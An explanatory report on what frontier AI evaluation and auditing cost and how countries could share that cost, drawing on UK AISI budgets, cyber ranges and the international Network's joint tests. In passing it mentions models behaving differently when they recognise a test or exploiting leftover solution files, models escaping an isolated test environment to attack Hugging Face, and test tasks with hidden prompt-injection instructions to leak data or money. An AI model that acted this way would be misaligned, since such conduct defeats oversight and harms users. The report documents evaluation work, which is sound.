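# Sharing the cost of evaluating and auditing frontier AI across countries

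## What evaluating and auditing a frontier AI model involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models write software, answer advanced questions in biology and chemistry, and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Some of these abilities would also help a criminal or a hostile state, so several governments have set up bodies to test the models in addition to the developers' own tests. The work requires specialist staff, secure computers, test material and the developer's cooperation. Its cost depends little on a country's population, so small states pay more per person and have the most to gain if countries can share the work.

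### The national institutes and their Network

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces these institutes back to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. It has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. The United States also announced an institute in November 2023, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Japan followed in February 2024. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. The European Union's AI Office, which dates from early 2024, evaluates models too, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act. For that reason, the European think tank CFG called it an outlier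 in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Here, "national institute" means any government-backed evaluator of this kind, whatever its official title.

Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to link their AI safety institutes, and the network began work that November. AISI lists ten members: the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Germany and Italy joined the Seoul agreement but are not listed as separate members. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members changed the name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or simply the Network). The United Kingdom became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement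 and evaluations driven forward*.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is an empirical test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. One example is the simulated cyber-attack that AISI ran on Claude Mythos Preview, a model the US developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

Evaluators start by choosing a risk. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written during the institute's first year, explains that staff looked for the risks with the greatest potential for harm and for areas where a government has expertise that others lack. Cyber-attacks meet both criteria. Evaluators then work out how a model's ability could lead to real-world harm, a step called risk modelling. In this example, an attacker breaks into a company's network, explores it, moves from machine to machine and eventually controls all of it. Detailed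 risk modelling often draws on highly sensitive information about real attackers, which an institute cannot freely share with a foreign partner.

Evaluators then need tasks to give the model. Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A program can check the answer, so scoring is cheap. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's suite has 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty, and AISI estimates that the hardest would typically require a human with more than ten years' experience. Each task tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack combines dozens of steps. To test whether a model can complete such a sequence, experts build a cyber range, a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across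 four subnetworks and about 20 machines.

A raw score means little without a human baseline. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, but it based this on judgement rather than a timed trial. Its baselines in chemistry and biology are firmer because it tested PhD holders or equivalent professionals, who scored 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology questions. Anyone running such a trial must decide, among other things, how expert the participants should be, how long they get, whether they may use the internet and whether to give them a reason to try hard.

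AISI also measures progress on its narrow cyber tasks in expert time. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months in November 2025 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Errors in the human times would not affect the doubling time if they were all by the same factor, but they would if they grew with the length of the task.

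Evaluators also need access to the model, which requires the developer's consent if the model runs only on the developer's computers. That access may be brief. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In AISI's early planning figures, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with manual work on each model take one to two weeks, and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of the model, can take several weeks.

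The next step is to run the tests. AISI writes its tests in Inspect, its own open-source software framework, and surrounds the model with a "scaffold" that gives it tools and handles errors. For The Last Ones, it told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best practice document from NAAIMES, warns evaluators to tune on one set of tasks and report results on another, since otherwise they will overstate what the model can do. It also recommends small trial runs before the expensive one.

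Evaluators score a model on a range by counting the steps it completes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and achieved a complete takeover in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished the range. With only ten attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, running from about 7% to about 65%. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on the same range. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The difference between one success and three is too small to separate the two models, so the average number of steps is more informative. Where a program can't check the answer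 to a task, evaluators often use a second language model to grade it with a marking scheme from experts. NAAIMES advises them to compare a sample of that model's marks with human ones.

Evaluation results are easy to misread. The Last Ones has no defenders and does not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it network access, and drew no conclusion about well-defended ones. The result is also a lower bound on the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit. On a second range, which simulates industrial control equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary office network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. Evaluators must also read the transcripts, since a model may find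 a leftover solution file or behave differently when it recognises a test.

The last step is the report. Canada's institute says in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the federal department ISED, that readers need enough information to understand the results, trust them and use them responsibly. According to AISI's summary of the Canadian advice in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), evaluators should state their purpose and method in full but withhold hazardous datasets and the details of jailbreaks, the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

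### Levels of access

How much testers can learn depends on what the developer gives them access to. The table simplifies Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy to four levels.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Query the released product, with its filters and usage limits | How the product behaves for an ordinary user | Comes too late to prevent a bad release; filters hide the model's full ability |
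| Pre-release version | Query the model before the public can | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, while the developer can still act | The final version may differ; refusals can look like inability |
| Version with safeguards off | Query a model that does not refuse, or one without its filters | Something closer to the upper limit of its abilities | Anyone who obtained this version could misuse it |
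| Model internals | Inspect the model's calculations and retrain it | Hidden abilities and behaviours that questioning misses | Exposes trade secrets and, at worst, the model itself |

To provide a model with "safeguards off", a developer can supply a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse harmful requests, switch off any classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs), or do both. In the comparison with Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards disabled, to reduce refusals. The public cannot use those versions, and an institute could not have repeated that part of the work without the developers' cooperation.

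Access to internals also comes in degrees. With what Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access, a tester might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, or train the model further on chosen data. White-box access also lets the tester see all of the model's internal states and gradients, the signals that guide training. The developer can provide either kind of access without handing over a copy of the model, through a controlled connection to its own servers or by hosting the tester on site. Either way, the developer spends staff time on each outside group it admits.

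### How an audit differs

An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, procedures and compliance. It may draw on evaluations, but it examines the company. In the cyber example, an evaluator tests whether the model can take over the network, while an auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it publicly described, whether the promised filters work, how well the company protects the model from theft and how it decided to release it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors need non-public material for this, including governance records and interviews with staff. They also propose that auditors examine models a company uses only internally, which tests of released products miss.

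Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information the company chooses to supply. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, though they concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Costs rise with each level because the auditor has to check more for itself. They want private firms and non-profits to do the audits, but who should pay these auditors is disputed.

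Neither an evaluation nor an audit certifies that a model is safe. In its first year, AISI considered the science too young to support such certification, and its later report on Mythos Preview was similarly cautious. For countries that hope to share the work, the practical difference is where it can be done. An institute can run many evaluations remotely from another continent, but a deep audit may need people in the company's offices, under its confidentiality terms.

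### What kind of cost each part is

A village fire station has fixed, indivisible and variable costs. Building the station and training the crew are fixed costs, because they are the same whether the village has three fires a year or thirty. The engine and crew are indivisible costs, because even a small village cannot buy a third of an engine or send out a third of a crew. Fuel and foam are variable costs, because they rise with every call-out.

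Evaluation has the same cost structure. The cyber range is a fixed cost, since AISI built it once and has used it on model after model. A secure test facility and the smallest team that can cover the necessary skills are both indivisible. Computing and analysts' hours vary with the number of models tested, and they can be substantial. Ten attempts at 100 million tokens each can use a billion tokens on one range for one model. Evaluators can reduce these variable costs. France's institute, in advice that AISI summarised, recommends first settling which decision the results will inform, then starting with light tests and going deeper only where they show a signal. The minimum team and the facility are harder to cut, and they largely determine what a small country can afford.

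Fixed costs can also recur, because better models make existing tests less useful. By the summer of 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, one of them in six of ten attempts and another in seven of ten. AISI had already written in its Mythos Preview report that ranges without defences would soon no longer distinguish between the best models, and it planned harder ones with active monitoring. Someone has to pay for these new ranges even if only one model is tested on them.

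### What countries can share

Some of these things can be shared without loss. Kenya can install Inspect, or Moonshot, a similar toolkit from Singapore, without taking it away from anyone else. Any government can also read a published finding, such as the Kimi K3 result, at no extra cost to the institutes that produced it. Staff time is limited, because a specialist who spends a week on one country's question cannot spend that week on another's. Secrets become less useful as more people learn them. Once test questions circulate, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will then make the model look better than it is. Access covers only the institute that received it. A developer that has opened an unprotected model to one institute has not agreed to admit nine more, each of which would need supervision and add a possible source of leaks.

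States can share the work in several ways, which differ in how much each country hands over to others. They can use common tools, where one institute writes the software or the method and the others use it at home. In a joint test, two or more institutes examine the same model together, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. Institutes can also divide the work, as those of Singapore, Canada and France did when they wrote separate papers for the Network on testing whole systems, on reporting and on scarce resources. They can exchange findings, sometimes including unpublished ones. Under mutual recognition, a country accepts another's test or certificate without repeating it. The fullest form of pooling is a common evaluator, a single body that several states pay for or staff and that tests on behalf of them all.

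## What it costs a country to run its own evaluator

The UK's AISI has published more about its resources than most national institutes. *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column in Mint, describes it as the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge models. AISI's budget gives an idea of what a large institute costs, but a country could spend much less, because AISI also does research and gives grants.

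### The British budget

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research budget plans, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four financial years. DSIT described this as enough to maintain current operations. The budget falls by 9% in cash terms after the first year, and inflation would reduce its value further. With 2% inflation, the £60 million for 2029/30 would be worth about £56.5 million at 2026/27 prices. DSIT treats all these figures as a guide and can move money between years.

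HM Treasury has since promised AISI an additional £120 million, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October. *Budget comments*, in the trade magazine Professional Security, reports that the Budget included the sum. The Treasury's announcement does not give a period for the spending. AISI's budget will be £90 million a year if it spends the money evenly over the four planned years, or £100 million in each of the last three years if it spreads the money evenly over those.

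Totals for several years are easily confused with annual budgets. Mint's column reports that AISI received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, but the £240 million is the sum of the four later annual budgets. In 2024 CFG listed the institute's funding as £100 million, secured until 2030. CFG's fuller description was an initial investment of over £100 million, plus a promise to keep annual funding at the 2024/25 level until 2030. Anyone who read the shorter version as a total for the whole period would have underestimated the cost several times over.

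AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. Its £66 million budget comes to at most £660,000 per technical employee, far more than a salary, because it also has to cover the other teams, computing and outside research. AISI's grants alone total more than £15 million, though it does not say over how many years. DSIT's annual report for 2025/26 says AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, or roughly a dozen a year since the institute took its present form in late 2023.

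AISI's £66 million budget may not include everything it uses. AISI separately lists priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and it can draw on the rest of the government for knowledge of real attackers. A country that matched only the £66 million would have to find other sources of computing power and security expertise.

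Other items in the October package are related to AISI's work but should not count toward its cost. HM Treasury is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits are worth more than three years of AISI's planned budget, so large-scale model use can evidently cost more than the staff who direct it. Accepting such credits would lower an evaluator's running costs but make it dependent on the companies it was supposed to test.

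### What other countries spend

Figures for other countries are mostly older. The US institute had $10 million for 2024/25 and, according to Araujo and colleagues, around a dozen staff. Mint's column gives the same annual budget for its successor in 2026. The UK's £66 million is about $89 million, nearly nine times the American figure, at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted AISI's additional £120 million to $161 million in October 2026. The United States has also run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026, according to Marta Granados Hernández's article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The $10 million may not include that process, so the gap in total government spending may be smaller.

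Canada allocated C$50 million to its institute over five years in its 2024 federal budget, an average of C$10 million a year. Singapore gave its Digital Trust Centre a S$50 million set-up grant in 2022. The centre only later became the country's AI safety institute, and CFG could not tell how much of the grant remained in 2024. CFG described the funding of the Japanese and French institutes as unclear. It left Australia and South Korea out of its comparison because they had announced few details of their plans, and its funding table has no entry for Kenya. The European Union's initial €46.5 million is not comparable because it paid for a regulator as well as an evaluator.

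The table compares these sums with each country's population and GDP. It uses round figures of 69.5 million people and £3 trillion for the UK, 340 million and $30 trillion for the United States, 41 million and C$3.1 trillion for Canada, and 5.6 million and S$690 billion for Singapore in 2022.

| Country | Published sum | Average per year | Per inhabitant | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2025/26 | £66m for one year | £66m | 95p a year | 0.002% |
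| UK, 2026/27 to 2029/30, original plan | £240m over four years | £60m | 86p a year | 0.002% |
| UK, same years, with the extra £120m spread evenly (assumed) | £360m over four years | £90m | £1.29 a year | 0.003% |
| United States | $10m a year | $10m | 3 cents a year | 0.00003% |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | C$10m | 24 cents a year | 0.0003% |
| Singapore | S$50m set-up grant | No annual figure | S$9, once | 0.007%, once |

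For a large rich country, even the British budget is a very small expense. To match the original plan, a country of one million people would have to spend £60 per person every year. If its people were as rich as the British, that would be about 0.14% of GDP, 70 times the UK's share.

Income matters as well as population. Kenya has more than 50 million people, but its GDP is around $130 billion. Matching AISI's £60 million budget would cost Kenya about 0.06% of GDP, some 30 times the British share. Lower local wages would not necessarily make an institute much cheaper, because evaluators compete with AI companies for staff. AISI recruited from Google DeepMind, which is also based in London, and from other leading developers. An institute in Nairobi would have to recruit many of the same people without a large developer nearby.

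### What the money pays for

Staffing is probably the hardest cost for a small country to reduce. Different risks need different specialists, which is one reason CEPA's article gives for doubting that AISI can cover everything. The article mentions METR, a research institute in Berkeley that tests whether models could replicate themselves, and Apollo Research, a London start-up that looks for deception and scheming. Neither skill helps much in judging whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

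AISI lists seven examples of its research areas, from cyber misuse to societal resilience. If its technical staff were divided evenly among them, each area would have about 15 people, slightly more than the entire US institute had in 2024. A smaller institute could concentrate on cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes or evades human oversight. It might employ five specialists for each risk, so that one resignation does not end the work, and five engineers and managers shared by all three groups. At an assumed £150,000 per person, including pension and office costs, these 20 people would cost £3 million a year. With half the staff, the institute would have to drop at least one risk or rely on one or two people for each.

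A secure facility must protect hazardous test material, secret information about attackers and access to unreleased models, and it must keep the model under test from doing damage outside. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a digital library that many AI developers use. An evaluator that gives a model hacking tools therefore needs strong isolation and people to monitor the model, even if it tests only one model a year. The example below assumes the facility costs £1 million a year.

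The cost of human baselines depends on how long the tasks take. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range. To replace that estimate with a timed trial, an institute might pay ten experts for 20 hours each. At an assumed £100 an hour, that would cost £20,000 for this one range, excluding recruitment, supervision and payments to participants who drop out.

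Computing costs rise with the number of tests. Ten attempts on The Last Ones can use a billion tokens, which would cost £10,000 at an assumed average price of £10 per million. To halve the width of the confidence interval, AISI would need about 40 attempts, at a cost of £40,000, because the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of attempts. Raising the token limit, which can reveal more of a model's ability, would also increase the cost.

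With these parts, a small evaluator's budget might look as follows. Every figure is an assumption for the purpose of illustration.

| Item | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| 20 staff | £3.0m a year |
| Secure facility | £1.0m a year |
| New tasks and cyber ranges | £1.5m a year |
| Human baselines | £0.5m a year |
| **Total fixed cost** | **£6.0m a year** |
| Computing, outside experts and extra analysts | £0.2m per model |

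This evaluator would cost a tenth of AISI's original annual plan. It would do little research of its own.

### Why fixed costs recur

Evaluators have to replace a test suite once the best models can complete all of it. How soon that happens depends on how much room for improvement the suite had at the start. Let *k* be the length of its longest tasks, in expert time, divided by the length of the tasks that the best models can already complete. If the length that models can complete doubles every *D* months, they catch up after

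*D* × log₂(*k*) months.

AISI's estimate of *D* for narrow cyber tasks was 4.7 months in February 2026. A suite whose hardest tasks are four times as long as the best models can manage would last two doublings, or 9.4 months. With tasks 16 times as long, it would last four doublings, or nearly 19 months. A suite that cost £1 million to build and lasted 9.4 months would cost about £1.3 million a year. The estimate is for short, separate tasks, and progress on long simulated attacks may be faster or slower. These projections also assume the trend continues.

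Replacement suites also tend to cost more than the ones they replace. To stay equally hard for the best models, tasks must double in length every 4.7 months too, which makes them almost six times as long after one year. The human baseline that cost £20,000 for a 20-hour task would then cost about £117,000. After two years, the task would take each expert nearly 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work, and the length of task that models can complete might double again in that time.

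Long before that point, evaluators are likely to save money by timing fewer people, timing only parts of a task or relying on judgement, each of which makes the results harder to interpret. The alternative is to keep paying for better tests. Countries have more reason to share this recurring expense than any other.

### When pooling saves money

Let *F* be the annual fixed cost of an evaluator, *v* the additional cost of testing one model and *m* the number of models tested in a year. A country on its own pays

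*F* + *mv*.

Now suppose that *n* countries share the fixed cost equally, while each still runs all the tests for itself. Each must also pay *c*, the cost of coordinating with the others and adapting the shared tests to its own needs. Each member then pays

*F*/*n* + *mv* + *c*.

The term *mv* is the same in both cases and cancels out. Pooling is cheaper whenever

*F*(1 − 1/*n*) > *c*.

With the assumed *F* of £6 million and ten members, the left side is £5.4 million, so the pool saves money as long as coordination and adaptation cost each member less than that. Two countries would save £3 million each before coordination costs. Most of the possible saving comes from the first few partners, since each member saves 80% of the fixed cost in a pool of five and 90% in a pool of ten.

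Suppose that *c* is £1 million and that each country tests ten models a year, a little fewer than AISI. Two countries, one with a million people and one with fifty million, would pay these amounts:

| Arrangement | Cost to each country | Per person, country of 1 million | Per person, country of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | £8.0m | £8.00 | 16p |
| Shared fixed cost, separate runs | £3.6m | £3.60 | 7p |
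| Shared fixed cost and shared runs | £1.8m | £1.80 | 4p |

Both countries save the same £4.4 million by sharing the fixed cost, because the formula does not include population. But if each were willing to spend £1 per inhabitant, about what the UK spends, the larger country would have £50 million. It could pay for this small evaluator six times over, so it might prefer to keep full control. The smaller country would have £1 million, which would not cover any of the three arrangements.

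The small country also could not afford an equal share of an evaluator of AISI's size. A tenth of the £50 million fixed cost is £5 million, or £5 per inhabitant, before the cost of any tests or coordination. The pool would need far more members, or larger countries would have to pay more than smaller ones.

A pool can grow too large, because *c* may rise as members join. Each new partner brings its own security rules, languages and priorities. Suppose each member's coordination cost is £100,000 times the number of members. Then *F*/*n* + *c* is lowest when *n* is the square root of *F* divided by £100,000, which is between seven and eight. Beyond that, each additional country raises every member's bill. A common secretariat could allow the pool to grow further if it replaced many separate arrangements between members.

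### Sharing the runs as well

The last row of the table assumes that the pool tests each model once and gives all ten members the results. Each member then pays

(*F* + *mv*)/*n* + *c*′,

where *c*′ is the cost of coordination under this closer arrangement. It is cheaper than going alone when (*F* + *mv*)(1 − 1/*n*) exceeds *c*′. In the example, sharing the runs saves each member another £1.8 million if *c*′ is no higher than *c*. It may well be higher, since members must agree on what to test and may need extra safeguards before they can receive sensitive results.

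Sharing the test runs as well as the fixed cost saves more when there are more models to test. At 30 models a year, the running costs in the example equal the fixed cost, and a country on its own would pay £12 million. Sharing only the fixed cost would reduce this to £7.6 million, and sharing the runs too would reduce it to £2.2 million.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, makes a similar argument. It compares training a model to writing a book and using the model to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the result, so countries can share that cost, while each needs computing for daily use in proportion to its own demand. The case for sharing is in one respect stronger for evaluation, because the cost of running the tests depends on the number of models, not on each country's population. If ten institutes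 run the same test on the same model, they pay ten times for much the same information.

Repeating a test can still catch mistakes. Suppose an evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, perhaps because it used poor prompts. If ten countries rely on its one test, there is a 20% chance that all of them will be wrong. If a second, equally reliable institute tests independently, the chance that both miss the ability falls to 4%. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because institutes that use the same software and tasks are likely to make the same mistakes. A sensible pool might therefore run most tests once and pay for a second, differently designed test where an error would be most dangerous. In the example, repeating two of the ten evaluations would add £0.4 million in total, or £40,000 per member.

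### Whether a small country needs a frontier evaluator

A country of one million people could do without a frontier evaluator. It could instead employ a few specialists to read other institutes' results and test the AI systems that its own hospitals, banks and ministries use. If it hired five specialists at £150,000 each and spent £250,000 on local tests, the total would be £1 million a year, or £1 per inhabitant, about what the UK spends per head.

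A small country has good reasons not to run its own evaluator. A model's ability to attack a computer network is largely the same wherever it runs, so the country would learn little by measuring it again. According to CEPA's article, AISI was the only non-American body with access to Mythos Preview to judge its safety, and it published its evaluation within a week. Every other government could read the findings for free. Some of AISI's work protects other countries even if nobody there reads it. The article also reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 before its release in 2025 that could have helped users develop biological weapons. The fixes came before the release, so users everywhere received the safer version.

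The reading team would still need skilled people. They would need to recognise, for example, that AISI's finding about Mythos Preview applied to small, weakly defended company networks, and work out how many of their own country's clinics and water companies had networks like that. They would also have to check whether the version AISI tested was the one sold locally, and whether its safeguards were on. People who have never run an evaluation may find such questions hard to answer. A small country could reduce this problem by sending staff to work temporarily at a larger institute, or by having them rerun a few published tests with free software such as AISI's Inspect.

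Local tests can find problems that a foreign institute has little reason to look for. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language that few of its developers speak. A model that is harmless in a chat window could leak patient records once a hospital gives it access to them. These tests require knowledge of local languages, laws and systems, but most do not require early access to the model, and many do not require a secure facility.

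The reading team depends on what others choose to test and publish. It can't ask for a test of the software in its country's power grid, and it won't see findings that the host government keeps secret. If the host stopped publishing, the small country would have staff who understand evaluations but no tests, facility or developer agreements of its own. Putting these in place would take time, and the country would need them most when a dangerous model had just appeared.

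Reading published evaluations for free also depends on someone else paying the fixed cost of producing them. The UK would probably keep funding AISI without contributions from a country of one million, because it wants the results for itself. The small country therefore has little financial reason to join a pool. If every country reasoned this way, there would be no published evaluations to read.

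The two choices overlap because a member of a pool also needs people who can understand the results and apply them at home. In the worked example, most of *c* pays for these people. A country that already has a £1 million reading team could take a full share in the pool, including its runs, for roughly another £0.8 million a year. To justify that expense, membership would have to provide things a reading team can't, such as a vote on what to test, access to unpublished results and some protection if one partner leaves. If the pool offered none of these, the small country would do better to keep the reading team and spend the £0.8 million on more local tests.

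### The laboratory in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has chosen to focus on local uses, although it is richer than most countries of its size. On 4 May 2026, its Cyber Security Council announced a National AI Test and Validation Lab with the software company Open Innovation AI and the US technology company Cisco. The state news agency WAM (2026) reported that the lab was already operating.

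The laboratory tests models, applications and AI agents, which are systems that can use software tools and take actions on their own. Its customers are government bodies, local developers who want to show that their products meet national requirements, and companies in areas such as finance, health care and energy. It checks for leaks of private data, tampering with the model before delivery, and vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of an AI system. It also examines what an agent could do with its tools. Systems that pass receive a national certification mark.

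The costs of such a laboratory differ from AISI's. AISI examines roughly a dozen models a year in depth. The UAE's laboratory aims to analyse tens of thousands of agents a year, and Open Innovation AI's chief executive expects the number could reach hundreds of thousands. At 100,000 a year, it would have to process about 270 a day. Experts could not spend weeks red-teaming each one, so the laboratory relies on automated tests. In the formula, *m* is very large, so *v* must be very small. Other countries could share the software and methods, but they would gain little from the results, because an agent connected to an Emirati ministry's files is unlikely to exist anywhere else.

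The UAE's laboratory assesses systems against existing frameworks, including the international standard ISO 42001 and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Cisco supplies some of the testing software and the secure infrastructure, which uses Nvidia chips. The laboratory therefore depends on foreign equipment and on companies that sell AI security products, although the head of the Cyber Security Council called it a "sovereign capability". It is unclear whether this is cheaper than a frontier evaluator, because the announcement gives no cost. The announcement also reports no test results.

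The tests listed in WAM's report can show that a system met certain requirements on the day of the test. The report goes further and describes the certification mark as clear assurance that a system is secure. None of the listed tests measures whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the report mentions no access to models before release. Thousands of certified agents may run on the same few foreign models. If one of those models had a dangerous ability or a hidden flaw, the UAE would probably have to learn of it from the developer or an institute abroad.

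## The international network's three joint tests and shared methods

Members of the Network carried out three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. In each one, several institutes examined the same models and divided the work. They wanted to learn how to test AI well, not to decide whether a model was fit for release. Anyone could already download most of the models. The tests are useful evidence on cost because they show which parts of an evaluation the institutes can do once for everyone and which they have to repeat.

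### The pilot and the multilingual test

The US, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the US company Meta, for academic knowledge, made-up facts and performance in different languages. Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so an institute could run a copy without asking Meta for access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, note that the languages included Swahili and Yoruba. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the Network's early tests showed that small changes in method could change the results considerably.

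The February 2025 exercise had one part on languages and another on cybersecurity. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). In the language part, the institutes tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

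The full test had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreak attempts, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each covered intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in total. Canada used shorter versions of the test, with 148 prompts in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages with Moonshot, its own testing software, and wrote the guide for the people who marked the answers. Japan translated one of the three source datasets for the whole group. Each institute then marked answers in one to three languages. Institutes could draw on outside experts, as Australia did with five research groups, including CSIRO's Data61 and the Gradient Institute.

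Human markers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models were usually a little safer in English, but no language fell more than about 15% behind it. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of those prompts acceptably. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 percentage points. Vij and colleagues did not reveal which model earned which score, so nobody could use the results to choose between the models.

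### The test of AI agents

Nine of the ten members, all except the United States, took part in the July 2025 exercise. They tested AI agents, mainly to improve testing methods rather than to rank models, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led that on cyber-attacks.

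*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 contributors. In the tests on fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages were the same as in the February test, except that Hindi was added and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. The report does not name the models, but describes Model A as a large closed model and Model B as a smaller open-weight one.

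Some tasks openly asked the agent to commit a crime. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. A few were harmless but vague, such as a request to send information to a contact when two contacts had the same name.

Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B passed 23% on average, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the February exercise, which tested ordinary chat, the best scores for some types of harm reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

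The pass rates also reflect both safety and competence. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused to do it or couldn't work out how. In English, agents failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canada's institute found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and suspected this was because they had more trouble following instructions in Farsi. It expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

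The sample was too small for fine comparisons. Singapore ran each of the 156 tasks only once per model and language, so a pass rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus about eight percentage points. The gap between Model A's scores of 57% in English and 47% in Farsi may therefore be partly due to chance.

For the cyber-attacks, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two other unnamed open-weight models, Models E and F. They gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench and 79 tasks from Intercode, both public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F in 56.5% and 8.2%. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

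| Exercise | Leads | Models tested | Languages | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, pilot | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba | Three subject areas |
| February 2025, languages | Singapore, with Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Ten | Up to 699 prompts per language |
| July 2025, fraud and leaks | Singapore | Models A and B | Nine | 156 tasks per language |
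| July 2025, cyber-attacks | UK | Models E and F | Not compared | 119 tasks, ten attempts each |

### One task from writing to checking

Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the July exercise, some of which mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service run by the Kenyan company Safaricom.

Kenya wrote the task in English, along with the tools the agent would need. The tools were simulations, so an agent could appear to send a message or move money without affecting anyone. The institutes also had to decide what counted as a pass. When asked to commit a crime, an agent passed only if it refused outright, so one that started a fraud and then stopped halfway failed.

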